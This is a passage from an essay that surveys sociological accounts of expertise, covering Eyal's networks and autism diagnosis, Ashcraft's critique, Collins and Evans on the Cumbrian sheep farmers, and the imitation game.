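Book critics and management consultants need no licence, which makes them useful for studying how people perform expertise. The sociologist Phillipa Chong interviewed 40 people who had reviewed fiction for major American newspapers. The management researcher Alaric Bourgoin spent 21 months as a participant observer in a French consulting firm, where he worked on three assignments and talked informally with 52 staff. In *Communicating Credibility by Expert Service Workers*, Chong and Bourgoin (2020) compared how the two groups try to make their judgements credible. They explicitly declined to judge whether what critics and consultants offer is "really" expertise.

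They found that both groups deliberately show their reasoning. A critic who thinks the characters in a novel are badly drawn will quote stilted dialogue, so that readers can reach the same conclusion themselves. Consultants write down their definitions, sources and the structure of their analysis, and take the client through them. Chong and Bourgoin argue that this openness works mainly by getting the audience to see the novel or the company as the expert sees it, rather than by letting the audience check for mistakes. Duke did much the same when he pointed at the screen.

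Both groups also try to keep their judgements impersonal. Many critics read a book twice, first as an ordinary reader would and then to test their first reaction. One who disliked an author's voice used the second reading to ask whether the fault lay in the book or in his own taste. Critics who let personal reasons decide can face ridicule. One prominent critic praised a book for such reasons when most others thought it clearly inferior, and colleagues joked about it for years.

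The firm keeps its individual consultants out of view. Its proposals describe types of consultant, such as a manager with an MBA and six to ten years' experience of running projects, without names or photographs. One partner said that a consultant should offer options based on objective analysis of the data, not an opinion. In practice, consultants develop their findings in discussion with the client, whose own views become part of the result. They then present the findings on slides, some of which come from a ready-made library. This is a clear case of naturalisation, because advice that several people worked out in conversation comes to look like the product of the firm's method.

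Chong and Bourgoin believe that both groups do this in good faith, as a way of testing their judgements. That is plausible for the critics, who do their second reading in private. But the evidence is mostly what critics and consultants said about themselves. The study did not measure whether readers or clients believed them more as a result, or whether the consultants' advice improved the companies that paid for it.

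### Teachers who have to earn it

With recordings of real conversations, researchers don't have to rely on what experts report. Marije van Braak filmed 41 group discussions at the eight Dutch institutes that train general practitioners. In each, about ten trainees and one or two teachers discussed the trainees' experiences at work. In *‘Doing being an expert’*, van Braak and Huiskes (2022) used conversation analysis, which examines talk turn by turn, to study how the teachers came across as experts. They concluded that this takes both teachers and trainees. The institute gives the teacher the role of expert, but the trainees have to go along with it.

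An earlier version in Van Braak's thesis, *Joint Construction of Educational Value* (2021), contains the fuller examples. Trainees sometimes ask for expertise. One had heard from a supervisor that first-year trainees worry too much about finding a diagnosis, and asked whether the teacher agreed. The teacher did, and said that about 90% of patients with a complaint like dizziness have no underlying disease. He added that general practice was ultimately about learning to tell them so. The trainee said yes, and another trainee gave skin problems as another example.

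Teachers who offer expertise unasked have a harder time. One trainee still felt bad after a row with a patient, and the teacher suggested that she drop in on a colleague to talk about it. She objected that the colleague would be busy seeing patients, and another trainee joked that they had always thought the teacher went skiing. In a different group, a trainee explained that doctors wean people off benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, by switching them to a long-acting drug. The teacher doubted this and thought the patient should switch to diazepam. Two trainees replied that diazepam was the long-acting drug, and the teacher said "okay".

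In Turner's account, an audience accepts or rejects an expert over years. These exchanges show that acceptance can also come and go within a minute, and that a teacher's title doesn't guarantee it. The diazepam exchange also counts against the strong claim. Conversation analysis can show that the teacher gave way to trainees of lower standing, but the trainees were right because of a pharmacological fact, which is how long diazepam stays in the body.

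### Faked performances

The obvious objection to Carr is that people can fake a good performance. In an American experiment from the early 1970s, researchers introduced an actor as Dr Myron Fox and had him lecture on game theory in medical education. They had coached him to fill the talk with contradictions, invented words and non sequiturs. The psychiatrists, psychologists and other educators who heard it mostly rated it well. In the debate over AI catastrophe, precise probabilities and fluent jargon can impress people in a similar way.

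If expertise is only enactment, then Dr Fox was an expert on game theory while he lectured, which few people would accept. Calling the lecture a fake implies that there is such a thing as real competence in game theory, which the actor lacked however well he spoke.

Carr's account can partly answer this because she counts objects as participants in an interaction. An impostor who charms a householder still has to deal with the pipe, which may go on leaking. This helps less when results are slow or unclear. A reorganised company may take years to fail, and the failure may have nothing to do with the reorganisation.

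Mehlenbacher (2022) gives a fuller answer, drawn from the study of rhetoric. In *Understanding Expertise*, the introduction to a book on the subject, she argues that expertise and expert status are both rhetorical. Aristotle defined rhetoric as the ability to see the available means of persuasion in each case, which is itself a skill, so she is not calling them empty talk. Experts have to earn an audience's trust, partly through their character and their goodwill towards that audience. Mehlenbacher holds that their status can still rest on real capacities and is not simply a public relations campaign, "although it may be in some cases".

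Mehlenbacher draws on the philosopher Julia Annas to separate a skill from a knack. Someone with a knack gets results but cannot explain them, whereas a skilled person also understands why the method works. Mehlenbacher adds *phronesis* to knowledge and skill. This is Aristotle's term for practical wisdom, the capacity to deliberate about a particular situation and choose well without being certain. A doctor who knows the guidelines for a disease and can carry out the treatment may still need practical wisdom to decide whether a frail 90-year-old patient should have it.

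Mehlenbacher also thinks that experts' hardest arguments may come from other experts, who understand the grounds for a claim nearly as well as the person making it. This fits the case of Dr Fox. His listeners were educators and clinicians, and a game theorist among them might have exposed him with one question. Collins and Evans later based a test, the imitation game, on the idea that insiders can catch an impersonator by asking questions.

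Mehlenbacher's reply shows that performance and competence can go together, so something rhetorical isn't necessarily fake. The reply is less help to outsiders trying to tell competent performers from incompetent ones. Explanations can also be part of the performance, and Eyal's plumber had an explanation for replacing the pipe. Other experts are better judges, but the medical faculty of Paris had many colleagues who believed in the same astrology. Practical wisdom is even harder to check. Mehlenbacher thinks experts need it most in uncertain situations at the limits of knowledge, and even a wise decision can turn out badly in those situations.

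## Eyal: expertise is a network that gets a task done

Gil Eyal starts with a task that somebody needs done and asks what it takes to do it, whereas Turner and Carr both start with a person whom other people treat as an expert. The task usually takes an expert along with many other people and things, and Eyal calls the whole arrangement a *network of expertise*. His 2013 paper, *For a Sociology of Expertise*, sets out this approach and uses it to explain why so many more American children now receive a diagnosis of autism.

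### Who controls a task and what it takes to do it

Eyal thinks that sociologists of the professions conflated the question of who controls a task with the question of how anyone manages to do it. He uses "expertise" to mean the capacity to do the task, and "experts" to mean the people who claim control of it. Abbott's account of contests over jurisdiction explains why some of those people get that control.

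Type 1 diabetes shows how different the two answers can be. In most countries only licensed professionals may prescribe insulin, so they have control. But a child with diabetes needs safe blood sugar levels day and night, and a doctor is almost never present. A parent reads a sensor, estimates the carbohydrate in a meal and works out a dose. A doctor set the rules for the dose, a manufacturer calibrated the sensor, and a school nurse takes over on weekdays. Even a specialist with thirty years' experience could not keep the child safe through a weekend without the insulin, the sensor and somebody to watch it.

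In *The Crisis of Expertise*, Eyal defines expertise as the capacity to carry out specialised tasks that people could not do without it, or would do more slowly, less well and with less certain results. He sees no logical reason to limit a description of this capacity to the expert's body.

Eyal therefore denies that expertise is either an attribution or an individual skill. Believing in the doctor would not be enough to keep the child's blood sugar in range, and experts could take all of their expertise with them to a new job if it were only an individual skill. Robert Huckman and Gary Pisano tested something close to the second point with heart surgeons in Pennsylvania who operated at more than one hospital. A surgeon's patients were less likely to die at a hospital where the surgeon had recently done more operations, but extra operations at other hospitals made no clear difference. Part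 of what looked like the surgeon's skill seems to have depended on a familiar team and equipment, though the hospitals still needed trained surgeons.

Eyal accepts the weak claim about recognition, because contests over jurisdiction help settle who gets to speak as an expert. He partly accepts the middle claim, because he counts clients and audiences as members of the network. But the network needs their cooperation as well as their recognition. A patient who admires the doctor but never takes the insulin will still fall ill. Eyal rejects the strong claim that recognition alone makes someone an expert.

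### What a network contains

Eyal and Grace Pok list what a researcher should look for in a network. Some members speak as experts, and others, such as clients, listen. Some people and instruments help produce knowledge without speaking for it, like the technician who runs a blood test. All of them attend to the same thing, which in diabetes is blood sugar. Translations let people with different jobs work together, so that a number on a screen can mean a chemical concentration to an engineer and two more units of insulin to a parent. The list also includes the people and ideas that a network shuts out, because shutting them out helps define what the members are doing.

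Most of this is easy to overlook when things go well. Eyal describes anaesthetists who prefer to ventilate a patient by squeezing a bag, even when a machine could do it, because they can feel through the bag how deeply the patient is under. With practice they stop noticing the bag, as people stop noticing a pen while they write. Someone watching sees only a skilled anaesthetist, but if the bag splits, everyone in the room remembers that the skill depended on it.

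This resembles what Carr calls naturalisation, in which expertise comes to look like something a person has. Carr mostly studies how talk produces this impression. Eyal also considers the role of equipment and other workers. He doesn't treat the impression as wholly false, because an expert does bring the parts of a network together, though only while the equipment works and the other workers cooperate.

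### Maps, monopolies and generosity

Abbott thought that abstract knowledge allows a profession to claim new problems. Eyal also wants to know how knowledge becomes abstract, and he borrows Latour's example of the map. Anyone can carry a map, copy it and compare it with another. To make one, crews measured the coast from ships, surveyors walked over the land, and draughtsmen turned columns of figures into lines. At each step the record lost detail and became easier to move. On this account, abstraction is a chain of practical transcriptions that a researcher can trace step by step. If a surveyor wrote down the wrong bearing for a reef, the mistake can pass along the chain to the map and mislead the sailors who trust it.

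Eyal also rethinks the power of experts. Sociologists of the professions usually look for monopoly over a task and for autonomy, which is freedom from outside supervision. Both benefit the experts, but a network may spread further if its members instead share their concepts and tools with other occupations, which Eyal calls generosity, and let clients help produce the knowledge and do the work, which is co-production. If diabetes specialists had kept the dosing rules to themselves, more patients would have had to come in for appointments, and patients' health would have been worse.

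### Why autism used to be rare

In 1989 the usual estimate was that about 1 child in 2,500 was autistic. By 2012 the official American estimate was 1 in 88. The latest official figure, from Shaw, Williams and colleagues' *Prevalence and Early Identification of Autism Spectrum Disorder Among Children*, is 1 in 31 eight-year-olds in 2022. The monitoring programme that produced this figure found 1 in 150 in 2000. The CDC, the American public health agency responsible for the programme, warns that the 16 areas it covers do not necessarily represent the whole country.

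Eyal begins by asking why psychiatrists found very little autism for decades, even though they had control of it from the start. This history doesn't fit the explanation a sociologist of the professions might look for, in which a group wins control of autism and then finds more of it.

Leo Kanner, a child psychiatrist at Johns Hopkins Hospital, described autism in 1943 based on eleven children. They kept apart from other people and became upset when their surroundings changed. Kanner believed they had good intellectual potential, which distinguished them from children with what doctors then called mental retardation. To tell the two groups apart, he had to observe the children at length and get a detailed history from their parents, such as the 33 typed pages that the father of his first patient sent him.

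Few doctors had Kanner's experience, and few families could supply a history like that. Other doctors referred children to him, and he told the psychologist Bernard Rimland that he turned away nine out of ten who arrived with the diagnosis. Actor-network theorists would call his clinic an obligatory passage point, a place everything has to go through. The diagnosis could not become common as long as it depended on one man's judgement.

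Most children with severe developmental problems never went to Baltimore. Doctors routinely advised parents to put them in state institutions, many of which offered little more than food, shelter and supervision. The staff had little reason to ask whether a child was autistic or retarded, because the child would get the same care either way.

The closing of these institutions is the turning point in Eyal's account. Their population in the United States peaked at almost 195,000 in 1967 and then fell for decades. More disabled children grew up at home, and a 1975 federal law required public schools to educate them. Schools, clinics and early-intervention programmes now had to work out what each child could do. Speech therapists cared more about whether a child was talking than about the old boundary between mental illness and retardation.

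Parents took on much of the work. Rimland, who worked for the navy and had an autistic son, published a book in 1964 arguing that autism was biological, at a time when many psychiatrists blamed cold mothers. The book included a diagnostic checklist, which parents filled in and posted to him. In 1965 he helped found a national society for autistic children. In Los Angeles the psychologist Ivar Lovaas taught parents to carry out behavioural therapy, and in North Carolina Eric Schopler's programme made them co-therapists.

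Parents and psychologists both gained from this alliance. The parents got methods they could use at home and people who listened to them instead of blaming them. The psychologists got children to study and adults willing to do many hours of therapy, and they no longer had to wait for a psychiatrist to send them patients.

Their tools also made diagnosis possible in more places. Families had once travelled to see Kanner, but Rimland could post them a checklist. Schopler and his colleagues developed the Childhood Autism Rating Scale, which reduces a child's behaviour to fifteen ratings and a total, with a score of 30 as the usual threshold for autism. Staff could learn to use it in places where nobody had Kanner's experience. It is still in use, and Shaw and colleagues list it among the tests that appeared most often in the records of eight-year-olds in 2022.

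Lovaas shared his methods freely too, in a manual that parents could follow. Psychologists who wanted a monopoly would have restricted the therapy to people with a licence. Some of that openness has since gone, because behaviour analysts set up their own certification board in 1998 and many American states now license them. Sharing methods may help a network grow, but its members can go back to guarding a monopoly once they have a secure income to protect.

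### What else could explain the rise

Eyal's history explains why the experts with formal control found so few cases, and why the number grew when parents and therapists joined in. But it covers only one example, and his was one of several competing explanations.

One explanation is that the definition of autism became broader. The American diagnostic manual loosened its criteria in 1987 and added Asperger's syndrome, a form without delayed speech, in 1994. This explanation is more a part of Eyal's account than a rival to it, because members of the network pressed for broader criteria. One of them was Lorna Wing, a British psychiatrist with an autistic daughter, who did much to redefine autism as a spectrum.

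Another explanation is that doctors gave a new label to children who would once have had a different one. The sociologists Marissa King and Peter Bearman estimated that changes in diagnosis from mental retardation to autism accounted for about a quarter of the increase in California's autism caseload between 1992 and 2005. Such changes cannot easily explain most of today's cases, because Shaw and colleagues found that only about 40% of autistic eight-year-olds whose cognitive ability was on record had an intellectual disability.

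King, Bearman and Ka-Yuet Liu also found that children in California were more likely to get a diagnosis if they lived very near a child who already had one. Parents seem to have learned from their neighbours what to look for and whom to ask. This fits easily into Eyal's account of expertise as a network, but it can also be explained without that account.

Autism itself may also have become more common, for instance because people now have children later in life. Eyal's account doesn't exclude this. But Psychiatric News' *Rising Prevalence of Autism Linked to Detection, Not True Epidemic* (2026) describes research that counts against a large real increase in recent years. The share of children diagnosed with autism by a given point stayed stable across twelve consecutive birth cohorts. Twelve years of births cover only part of a rise that has lasted for decades, so an earlier real increase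 remains possible.

The official counts also depend heavily on local arrangements. Shaw and colleagues counted a child as autistic if the records contained a written diagnosis from an evaluation, a school's decision that the child qualified for special education because of autism, or a medical code for the condition. About a third of these children had all three. Requiring a written diagnosis would have cut the estimate from 32.2 to 22.5 per 1,000. Prevalence ranged from 9.7 per 1,000 in Laredo, Texas, to 53.1 in the Californian area. Children in Laredo typically got their first diagnosis almost three years later than children in the Californian area.

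Before 2016 the programme found the highest prevalence among white children and in richer neighbourhoods. In 2022 white children had the lowest prevalence of any racial or ethnic group in the study. It is hard to think of a biological cause that would reverse this pattern so quickly, but diagnosis can reach new families within a few years.

A change of definition can also lower the count. The Transmitter's *Prevalence of profound autism declines with new definition* (2026) describes a CDC study that began to consider adaptive scores, which measure everyday abilities such as communicating and dressing. As a result, fewer children met the definition of profound autism.

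All this fits Eyal's general picture better than it fits his particular claim about institutions. The institutions began to empty around 1970, but diagnoses rose most steeply after 1990. Eyal can plausibly reply that schools, therapies and tests took time to develop, but a theory that allows for a delay of any length is difficult to refute. Comparing countries that closed their institutions at different times is a stronger test than the history of one country.

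The growth of a network also doesn't prove that its members are good at the task. In the early 1990s many American parents and therapists took up facilitated communication, in which a helper supports the hand or arm of someone who cannot speak while that person types. Its network included keyboards, workshops, an institute at Syracuse University and parents who badly wanted it to work. When researchers then showed the helper one picture and the autistic person a different one, the typed answers named the helper's picture. Facilitated communication had spread through generosity and co-production, but it did not meet Eyal's own definition of expertise, because it did not enable anyone to say what they could not say before.

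### How people came to talk about "expertise"

*The Crisis of Expertise* approaches expertise through the history of the word, which some English speakers disliked when it arrived from French. In 1891 John Earle, professor of Anglo-Saxon at Oxford, gave it as an example of a coarse new coinage, quoting an 1876 article in The Times. Well into the twentieth century, people were just as likely to write "expertness" as "expertise".

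Using Google's collection of scanned books, Eyal found that the word "expertise" became 4,300% more frequent between 1955 and 2000, while "expert" rose by only about 30% and "professions" declined slightly. He attributes the rise of "expertise" to doubt about who the experts are, as with the New Deal commissions. He finds the usual explanation, that modern societies rely more on experts, too easy, because people had long discussed experts without needing the word "expertise".

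The lawyers who argued over those commissions had already raised most of the difficulties. Opponents of the commissions said that an expert must have specialised knowledge that ordinary people lack and that meets a reasonably objective standard of certainty. They said that deciding on a fair price for a service met neither condition. They also asked what a court should do if a commission disagreed with other experts, since the commission would have to be more expert than all of them to settle the dispute.

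From the 1960s, similar arguments broke out in many places. Computer scientists proposed that a program could do an expert's work, and patients said living with a disease had taught them things their doctors did not know. Lawsuits over drugs and pollution set one group of scientists against another, and American judges eventually had to assess the scientists' methods for themselves. Governments were also making more decisions about technical subjects such as pollution and inflation, so people asked how much say voters still had.

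Eyal concludes that expertise is "a historically specific way of talking". People talk this way when many rivals claim to be experts, the old ways of choosing between them no longer work, and governments and courts still need expert advice.

### Why the word cannot settle the argument

Collins and Evans hope that a good theory of expertise will help the public decide whom to listen to. Eyal thinks no theory can do this, because people disagree about what expertise is for the same reasons they disagree about who should have influence. The builders of early expert systems wanted knowledge to be explicit and public. Others favour long experience, or want patients and parents to have a say. Anyone who picks a definition takes a side, because each definition raises the standing of some people and lowers that of others.

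Eyal also argues that science and policy move at different speeds, which he compares to lanes on a three-lane road. Pure science is in the slow lane, where researchers can always run another experiment. Law and policy are in the fast lane, because judges and ministers have to decide. Between them is regulatory science, where experts turn unfinished research into safety limits and guidelines that officials can use at once. Regulators may not be able to wait for the long run, when scientists like to say errors come to light.

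One of Eyal's examples is the artificial sweetener cyclamate. American regulators regarded it as safe for decades, until evidence that it might cause cancer led to a ban around 1970. In the mid-1980s the public heard that it might not cause cancer, and a year later that it was unsafe in combination with saccharin. Eyal thinks people can doubt the next announcement without being ignorant or resentful. Some of these questions belong to what the physicist Alvin Weinberg called trans-science, which covers questions that people can ask scientists but that science can't answer.

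### Whether the two accounts fit together

In 2013 Eyal treated expertise as a real capacity. In the first chapter of his 2019 book, he writes that expertise is neither a thing nor a set of skills that an individual or even a group possesses. He seems to have changed his mind, but he anticipates the objection and opens the second chapter by admitting that a way of talking will not fix his car. Later in that chapter he describes expertise as a capability that depends on a network, citing the 2013 paper in support.

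The two positions are compatible if the first chapter is about the word "expertise" and the second is about one of the things people use the word for. When astronomers redefined "planet" in 2006, Pluto stopped being classified as one, but its orbit didn't change. Similarly, lawyers and sociologists can disagree about whom to call an expert, while some arrangements of people and equipment still land aircraft more safely than others.

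This reading makes Eyal consistent, but it also makes his conclusion less sweeping. If expertise is a capacity to do a task better, then results can sometimes show who has it. The researchers who tested facilitated communication did not need an agreed theory of expertise. Eyal looked for a touchstone behind the realist idea of expertise and found a temporary assembly of people and things instead, but an assembly can be tested just as a person can. No single person makes air travel safe, for example, yet anyone can compare the accident records of two airlines.

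Eyal's argument is more convincing where people disagree about what the task is. His best example is the French Muscular Dystrophy Association. For years scientists told parents that nothing could be done for their children until researchers understood the causes of the disease. The parents replied that a good deal could be done to help the children live longer and more comfortably. They formed the association, in which a board of parents directs the research and the scientists advise. People could measure which team was better at finding genes, or at keeping children comfortable, but those results would not determine how much of the money should go to each goal.

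Results are also little help when they arrive after the decision. An official who has to rule on a sweetener this year cannot use cancer figures that won't exist for thirty years. In such cases Eyal's doubt about using expertise as the standard seems right, mainly because the evidence is missing rather than because of the history of the word.

### Ashcraft's objection

The communication scholar Karen Lee Ashcraft welcomes Eyal's turn from experts to expertise but thinks he leaves the experts behind too quickly. People judge knowledge partly by who has it. They tend to see a skill as technical and difficult when they associate it with high-status men, but may call a similar skill a natural talent when they associate it with women. Ashcraft uses "face value" to mean merit that people presume in this way, before anyone has tested it.

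Her main example is the airline pilot. People first knew fliers from stunt shows, and many were afraid to get into an aeroplane. Airlines modelled the pilot's new image on a ship's captain, giving him a uniform with marks of rank and a bulky navigation case. Sometimes they gave a single pilot a wedding ring to suggest a dependable father. They also kept women and Black men out of the cockpit for decades. Passengers came to see flying as the work of a calm technical authority, though stunt flying had also required great skill.

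Eyal could reply that much of this history concerns recognition, while he was explaining the capacity to fly, and a wedding ring doesn't help a pilot land in fog. But the two are hard to separate over time, because recognition at one date affected who could be competent later. Airlines that would not hire women gave them no chance to gain experience in airliners, and manufacturers designed cockpits around the average man's reach and strength. As a result, women really were less able to do the job in those cockpits, for reasons unrelated to aptitude.

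Ashcraft makes a similar complaint about the autism case. She thinks Eyal almost ignores gender and race, even though mothers were central. Psychiatrists had blamed mothers for the condition, and mothers later did much of the therapy at home, which could take 40 hours a week under Lovaas's programme. Some gave up jobs to do this work unpaid, which makes calling it co-production seem less generous.

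Ashcraft therefore proposes adding to Eyal and Pok's list the relation between a network's experts and the different value that a society places on different kinds of people. A post on the sociology blog Work in Progress makes the related argument that networks of expertise can themselves be gendered. Eyal could accept both additions, since he already counts exclusions as part of a network. Ashcraft's criticism is that he seldom follows them up.

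### Expertise at work

Researchers who study organisations have taken up Eyal's idea in the last few years, and some distinguish capacity from recognition more explicitly than he did. Elmholdt, Huising and Mäkinen (2026), in *Expertise In and Around Organizations*, point out that virologists can make vaccines that work even though some people refuse to recognise their expertise, while astrologers have believers but cannot predict. They argue that researchers need to study both how people acquire a capacity and how audiences come to value it.

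One chapter in their collection, by Kajsa Lindberg and Elena Raviola, is about surgical robots. A hospital that buys a robot still needs someone to set it up, position it, clean it and keep it working. Experienced nurses taught themselves to do this, without instructions from the hospital, because they felt responsible for the patients' safety. Robotic surgery could not be safe or efficient without their work. Someone who studied only who controls the operation would focus on the surgeon and could easily miss the nurses' work.

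Management consultants show how much a network depends on the client. *Networks of expertise*, by Elmholdt and Elmholdt, examines consultants whose work involved the everyday practice of medical staff. The consultants mediated between that practice and the ambitions of top managers, and they changed the content of the process to make it work with the client. Elmholdt and Elmholdt conclude that the consultants' expertise was neither a label nor simply a skill, which agrees with Eyal's position.

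An employer can also affect which kinds of expertise exist. In *Generating, Grading, and Ghosting*, Monteiro (2024) uses a field study of an aeronautical engineering unit to argue that the way an organisation arranges its experts shapes their expertise.

Other organisations affect which experts the public hears. In the same collection as the robot study, Noah Benjamin-Pollak and Arvind Karunakaran describe a series of filters between scientists and a general audience. Some scientists stay out of public debate because they expect their colleagues to disapprove. Press officers promote only some of those who are willing, and journalists then invite the ones they prefer. Elmholdt, Huising and Mäkinen report that Benjamin-Pollak and Karunakaran suggest women and racialised minorities are especially likely to drop out along the way. Viewers see only the people who got through, and cannot tell from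 the programme whether better-informed scientists declined to appear or were never invited.

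## Collins, Evans and Goldman: expertise is real whether or not it is recognised

Harry Collins and Robert Evans agree with Eyal that expertise is a real capacity. But they locate it in groups of specialists and the people those groups train, while Eyal locates it in networks that include equipment. Alvin Goldman locates it in what a person knows and can do for others.

### Why sociologists had stopped recommending anyone's advice

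In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Collins and Evans (2002) divide research on science into three periods, which they admit is a simplification. In the 1950s and 1960s, most social scientists assumed that scientific training entitled people to speak with authority, often outside their own field. From the early 1970s, sociologists studied scientific disputes closely and found that experiments and observations alone did not settle them, and that social factors also played a part. This made it much harder to argue that people should listen to scientists because scientists have special access to the truth.

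Collins had done some of this research, and he and Evans did not want to retract it. But they thought it had left sociologists with no reason to prefer anyone's advice. Sociologists now studied how people come to be called experts. One critic of a draft of the paper concluded that they could identify the experts in a dispute "only after the dust has settled", when it was clear whose claims had convinced people. A minister who has to decide this month whether beef is safe to eat needs to know who the experts are before then.

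Collins and Evans distinguish two problems. The *Problem of Legitimacy* is that the public may reject decisions that a few certified experts make in private. Sociologists had helped with the first problem by showing that people without certificates sometimes know things the certified experts don't. The *Problem of Extension* is how many more people should take part in these decisions. If nothing real distinguishes experts from other people, there is no reason to exclude anyone, or to prefer a toxicologist's opinion of a pesticide to a passer-by's.

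Collins and Evans treat expertise as real and base it on experience instead of truth. One of their arguments comes from their own work. A sociologist who wants to study physicists usually can't follow what they are saying at first. Collins learned to talk about gravitational waves but failed completely with the theory of amorphous semiconductors. If expertise were only a label, it would be hard to explain why sociologists have to work so hard to acquire it, or why they sometimes fail by their own standards.

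### Doing the work and talking about it

*Contributory expertise* is the ability to do a field's work well enough to add to it, whereas interactional expertise is fluency in the field's language without the ability to do its work. Collins and Evans originally described interactional expertise as enough to have interesting conversations with specialists and analyse their field sociologically.

Collins's argument with Barry Barish in 2000 shows how demanding this can be. Barish directed LIGO, the American project to detect gravitational waves, and wanted to build detectors 4 kilometres long after tests on a 40-metre prototype. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) prints part of the transcript. Barish reasoned that a detector a hundred times longer would be sensitive enough even if its noise were controlled no better than the prototype's. Collins asked whether the prototype had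 used power recycling, which builds up more light inside the instrument and which the large detectors would need. It had not, and Barish agreed that power recycling could add noise, but he considered this a technical problem and not a fundamental one.

Collins had taken his general case from a dissatisfied LIGO scientist, but he had to understand the design to see where Barish's argument was open to question. The detectors later reached their planned sensitivity, so his ability to ask a good question did not make Collins a better judge of the project than Barish.

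People acquire both kinds of expertise through *socialisation*, or long contact with specialists. They can't get it from books alone, because much of what specialists know is tacit. There may be only a dozen scientists at the centre of a dispute, and long experience in a specialist group, rather than any certificate, distinguishes them from others in their discipline. Collins and Evans describe expertise as the group's "collective property".

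It follows that people without certificates can be experts if they have the right experience, and that scientists have no special authority on technical questions outside their own specialism, where Collins and Evans count them as ordinary citizens.

### The Cumbrian sheep farmers

The main example of expertise without certificates is the Cumbrian sheep farmers whose story Eyal retells. The agriculture minister, Michael Jopling, announced the 21-day ban on 20 June 1986. According to Hansard (1986), the official record of Parliament, he spoke of an "expected fall in levels" and said they would drop before the lambs went to market.

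This forecast was reasonable. Nisbet (2026), in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, explains that lambs lose about half their caesium every 12 days. Officials had found 1,500 becquerels per kilogram in Cumbrian lamb, above the limit of 1,000. At that rate of loss, the level in a lamb that ate no more caesium would fall below the limit in about a week and reach roughly 450 in three weeks.

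But the lambs did eat more caesium. The scientists had assumed that it would stick to the soil, as it does in lowland clay, so that new grass would be clean. Wynne explains in *Misunderstood misunderstanding* that caesium stays mobile in the acid, peaty soil of the hills. Plants took it up through their roots, and the sheep ate it again. On 24 July the government extended the ban indefinitely. The following April, Jopling conceded that these soils were "not binding caesium as efficiently as lowland soils" (Hansard, 1987).

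The first restrictions covered more than 9,000 farms and 4 million sheep across the United Kingdom. The last ended in June 2012, after regulators calculated that people who ate the lamb would receive a very low dose of radiation.

Eyal credits the farmers with expecting the contamination to last. Wynne instead credits them with detailed knowledge of sheep, grass and hills. The people who say they foresaw the caesium problem were ecologists, some of whom told Wynne's team afterwards that they had warned the government but that advisers who thought mainly in terms of physics had ignored them.

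The farmers' knowledge still mattered, because the official advice depended on what sheep would do. Scientists advised farmers to keep their lambs longer on the cleaner grass in the valleys. Every hill farmer knew that valley grass was scarce, and one said it would be "reduced to a desert in days". An official also suggested feeding the sheep straw, but one farmer had never known a sheep to show any interest in it.

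The clearest case was a trial of bentonite, a clay mineral that binds caesium. Scientists spread different amounts of it on fenced plots of hillside and compared the sheep that grazed there. The farmers objected that these sheep were used to roaming and would lose condition behind fences. Wynne reports that the scientists ignored them and later quietly abandoned the experiments for the reason the farmers had given. Bentonite itself remained of interest, and Beresford, Lamb and colleagues (1989) published research on treating pasture with it in *The effect of treating pastures with bentonite on the transfer of 137Cs*.

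Many sociologists called the farmers "lay experts". Collins and Evans reject the phrase because it suggests that the public in general has expertise. In their view, the farmers were experts without certificates. They belonged to a small group with specialised knowledge, which older farmers had passed on to younger ones by talking and working with them.

Collins and Evans use a thought experiment to separate this knowledge from the farmers' rights. They imagine that London financiers had bought the farms just before the accident and kept the farmers on as managers. The financiers would have gained the owners' right to a say in what happened to the sheep, but would have known no more about sheep than before.

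The farmers were also suspicious of Sellafield, the nearby nuclear plant. Scientists insisted that the mixture of caesium isotopes pointed to Chernobyl. They later admitted that only about half of the caesium came from Chernobyl, and that other sources included weapons tests and a 1957 fire at Sellafield. So the farmers were partly right, but largely because they remembered how secretive officials had been about the fire. Collins and Evans call this *discrimination*, the ability to judge a claim by what you know about the people making it. They distinguish it from the farmers' contributory expertise, which concerned sheep and the land.

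The farmers had little influence because they could not talk to the scientists in scientific terms, and the scientists did not learn to talk to them. Collins and Evans argue that only one side needs interactional expertise for two groups to combine what they know. The scientists could have acquired it, or someone such as Wynne could have represented the farmers. AIDS activists in San Francisco learned the language of medical research themselves, and researchers then began to listen to them about clinical trials.

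The same theory sometimes supports giving the public less of a role. In 1984 the British electricity authority crashed a train into a flask for carrying nuclear fuel, in front of spectators and television cameras. The flask survived, and the authority's chairman presented this as proof of safety. Greenpeace experts pointed out that the organisers had removed the wheels from the flask's wagon and that there were no rails beyond the point of impact. Wheels or rails might have made the damage worse. Collins later showed the film to university audiences and asked them to criticise the test, but they never noticed that the wheels and rails were missing, though the film showed this.

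### The imitation game

Collins and Evans test interactional expertise with the *imitation game*, which they adapted from Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. A judge with a given expertise questions two hidden people, one who shares it and one who is pretending to, and tries to tell from their answers which is which.

Their first experiments of this kind involved colour-blindness and perfect pitch. Colour-blind people have spent their lives among people who talk about colour, but most people without perfect pitch have rarely heard anyone discuss what it is like to have it. If fluency comes from conversation, colour-blind people should be better at pretending, and they were. Collins and Evans then tested people who had been blind from a very early age, hoping to find the point at which conversation was no longer enough, but to their surprise they did not find it.

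In the best-known test, Collins pretended to be a gravitational-wave physicist. A physicist in the field set seven technical questions, which Collins and a real gravitational-wave physicist answered quickly without looking anything up. Nine more physicists in the field compared the two sets of answers. Seven could not decide who was the real physicist, and the other two picked Collins.

The first test compared Collins with only one physicist, who might have written unusually poor answers. In a second test, reported in *Are experts right or are they members of expert groups?* (Collins 2018), markers graded answers from Collins, a small panel of gravitational-wave physicists, physicists from other fields and people who were not physicists. Collins did nearly as well as the panel and clearly better than the other two groups. This suggests that he had learned something about gravitational-wave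 physics that a general training in physics does not provide.

Passing does not show that Collins could do the physics. The rules of the first test barred mathematical questions and personal ones, such as who had supervised the candidate's doctorate. The organisers also edited the answers to remove signs of style. Collins accepts that nobody learns to ride a bicycle by talking about it, but he claims that someone who has spent long enough among cyclists could discuss riding as well as a cyclist can.

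Failing the game does not show that a person lacks interactional expertise, either. Collins and Evans deny that anyone has to pass it to count as having this expertise. Collins himself had spent about a decade in close contact with the physicists, which few researchers can do. Most of their experiments compare groups, so they reveal little about any one person.

In *Spot the physicist*, Physics World's reviewer of Collins and Evans's book *Rethinking Expertise* objected to the test's ban on mathematics. Collins and Evans had defended the ban by arguing that physicists don't do mathematics while discussing a project or refereeing a paper. The reviewer asked an experimental gravitational-wave physicist, who said mathematics was central to the work. The reviewer also thought that a physicist from another field would referee a paper on gravitational waves better than a sociologist who had passed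 the test.

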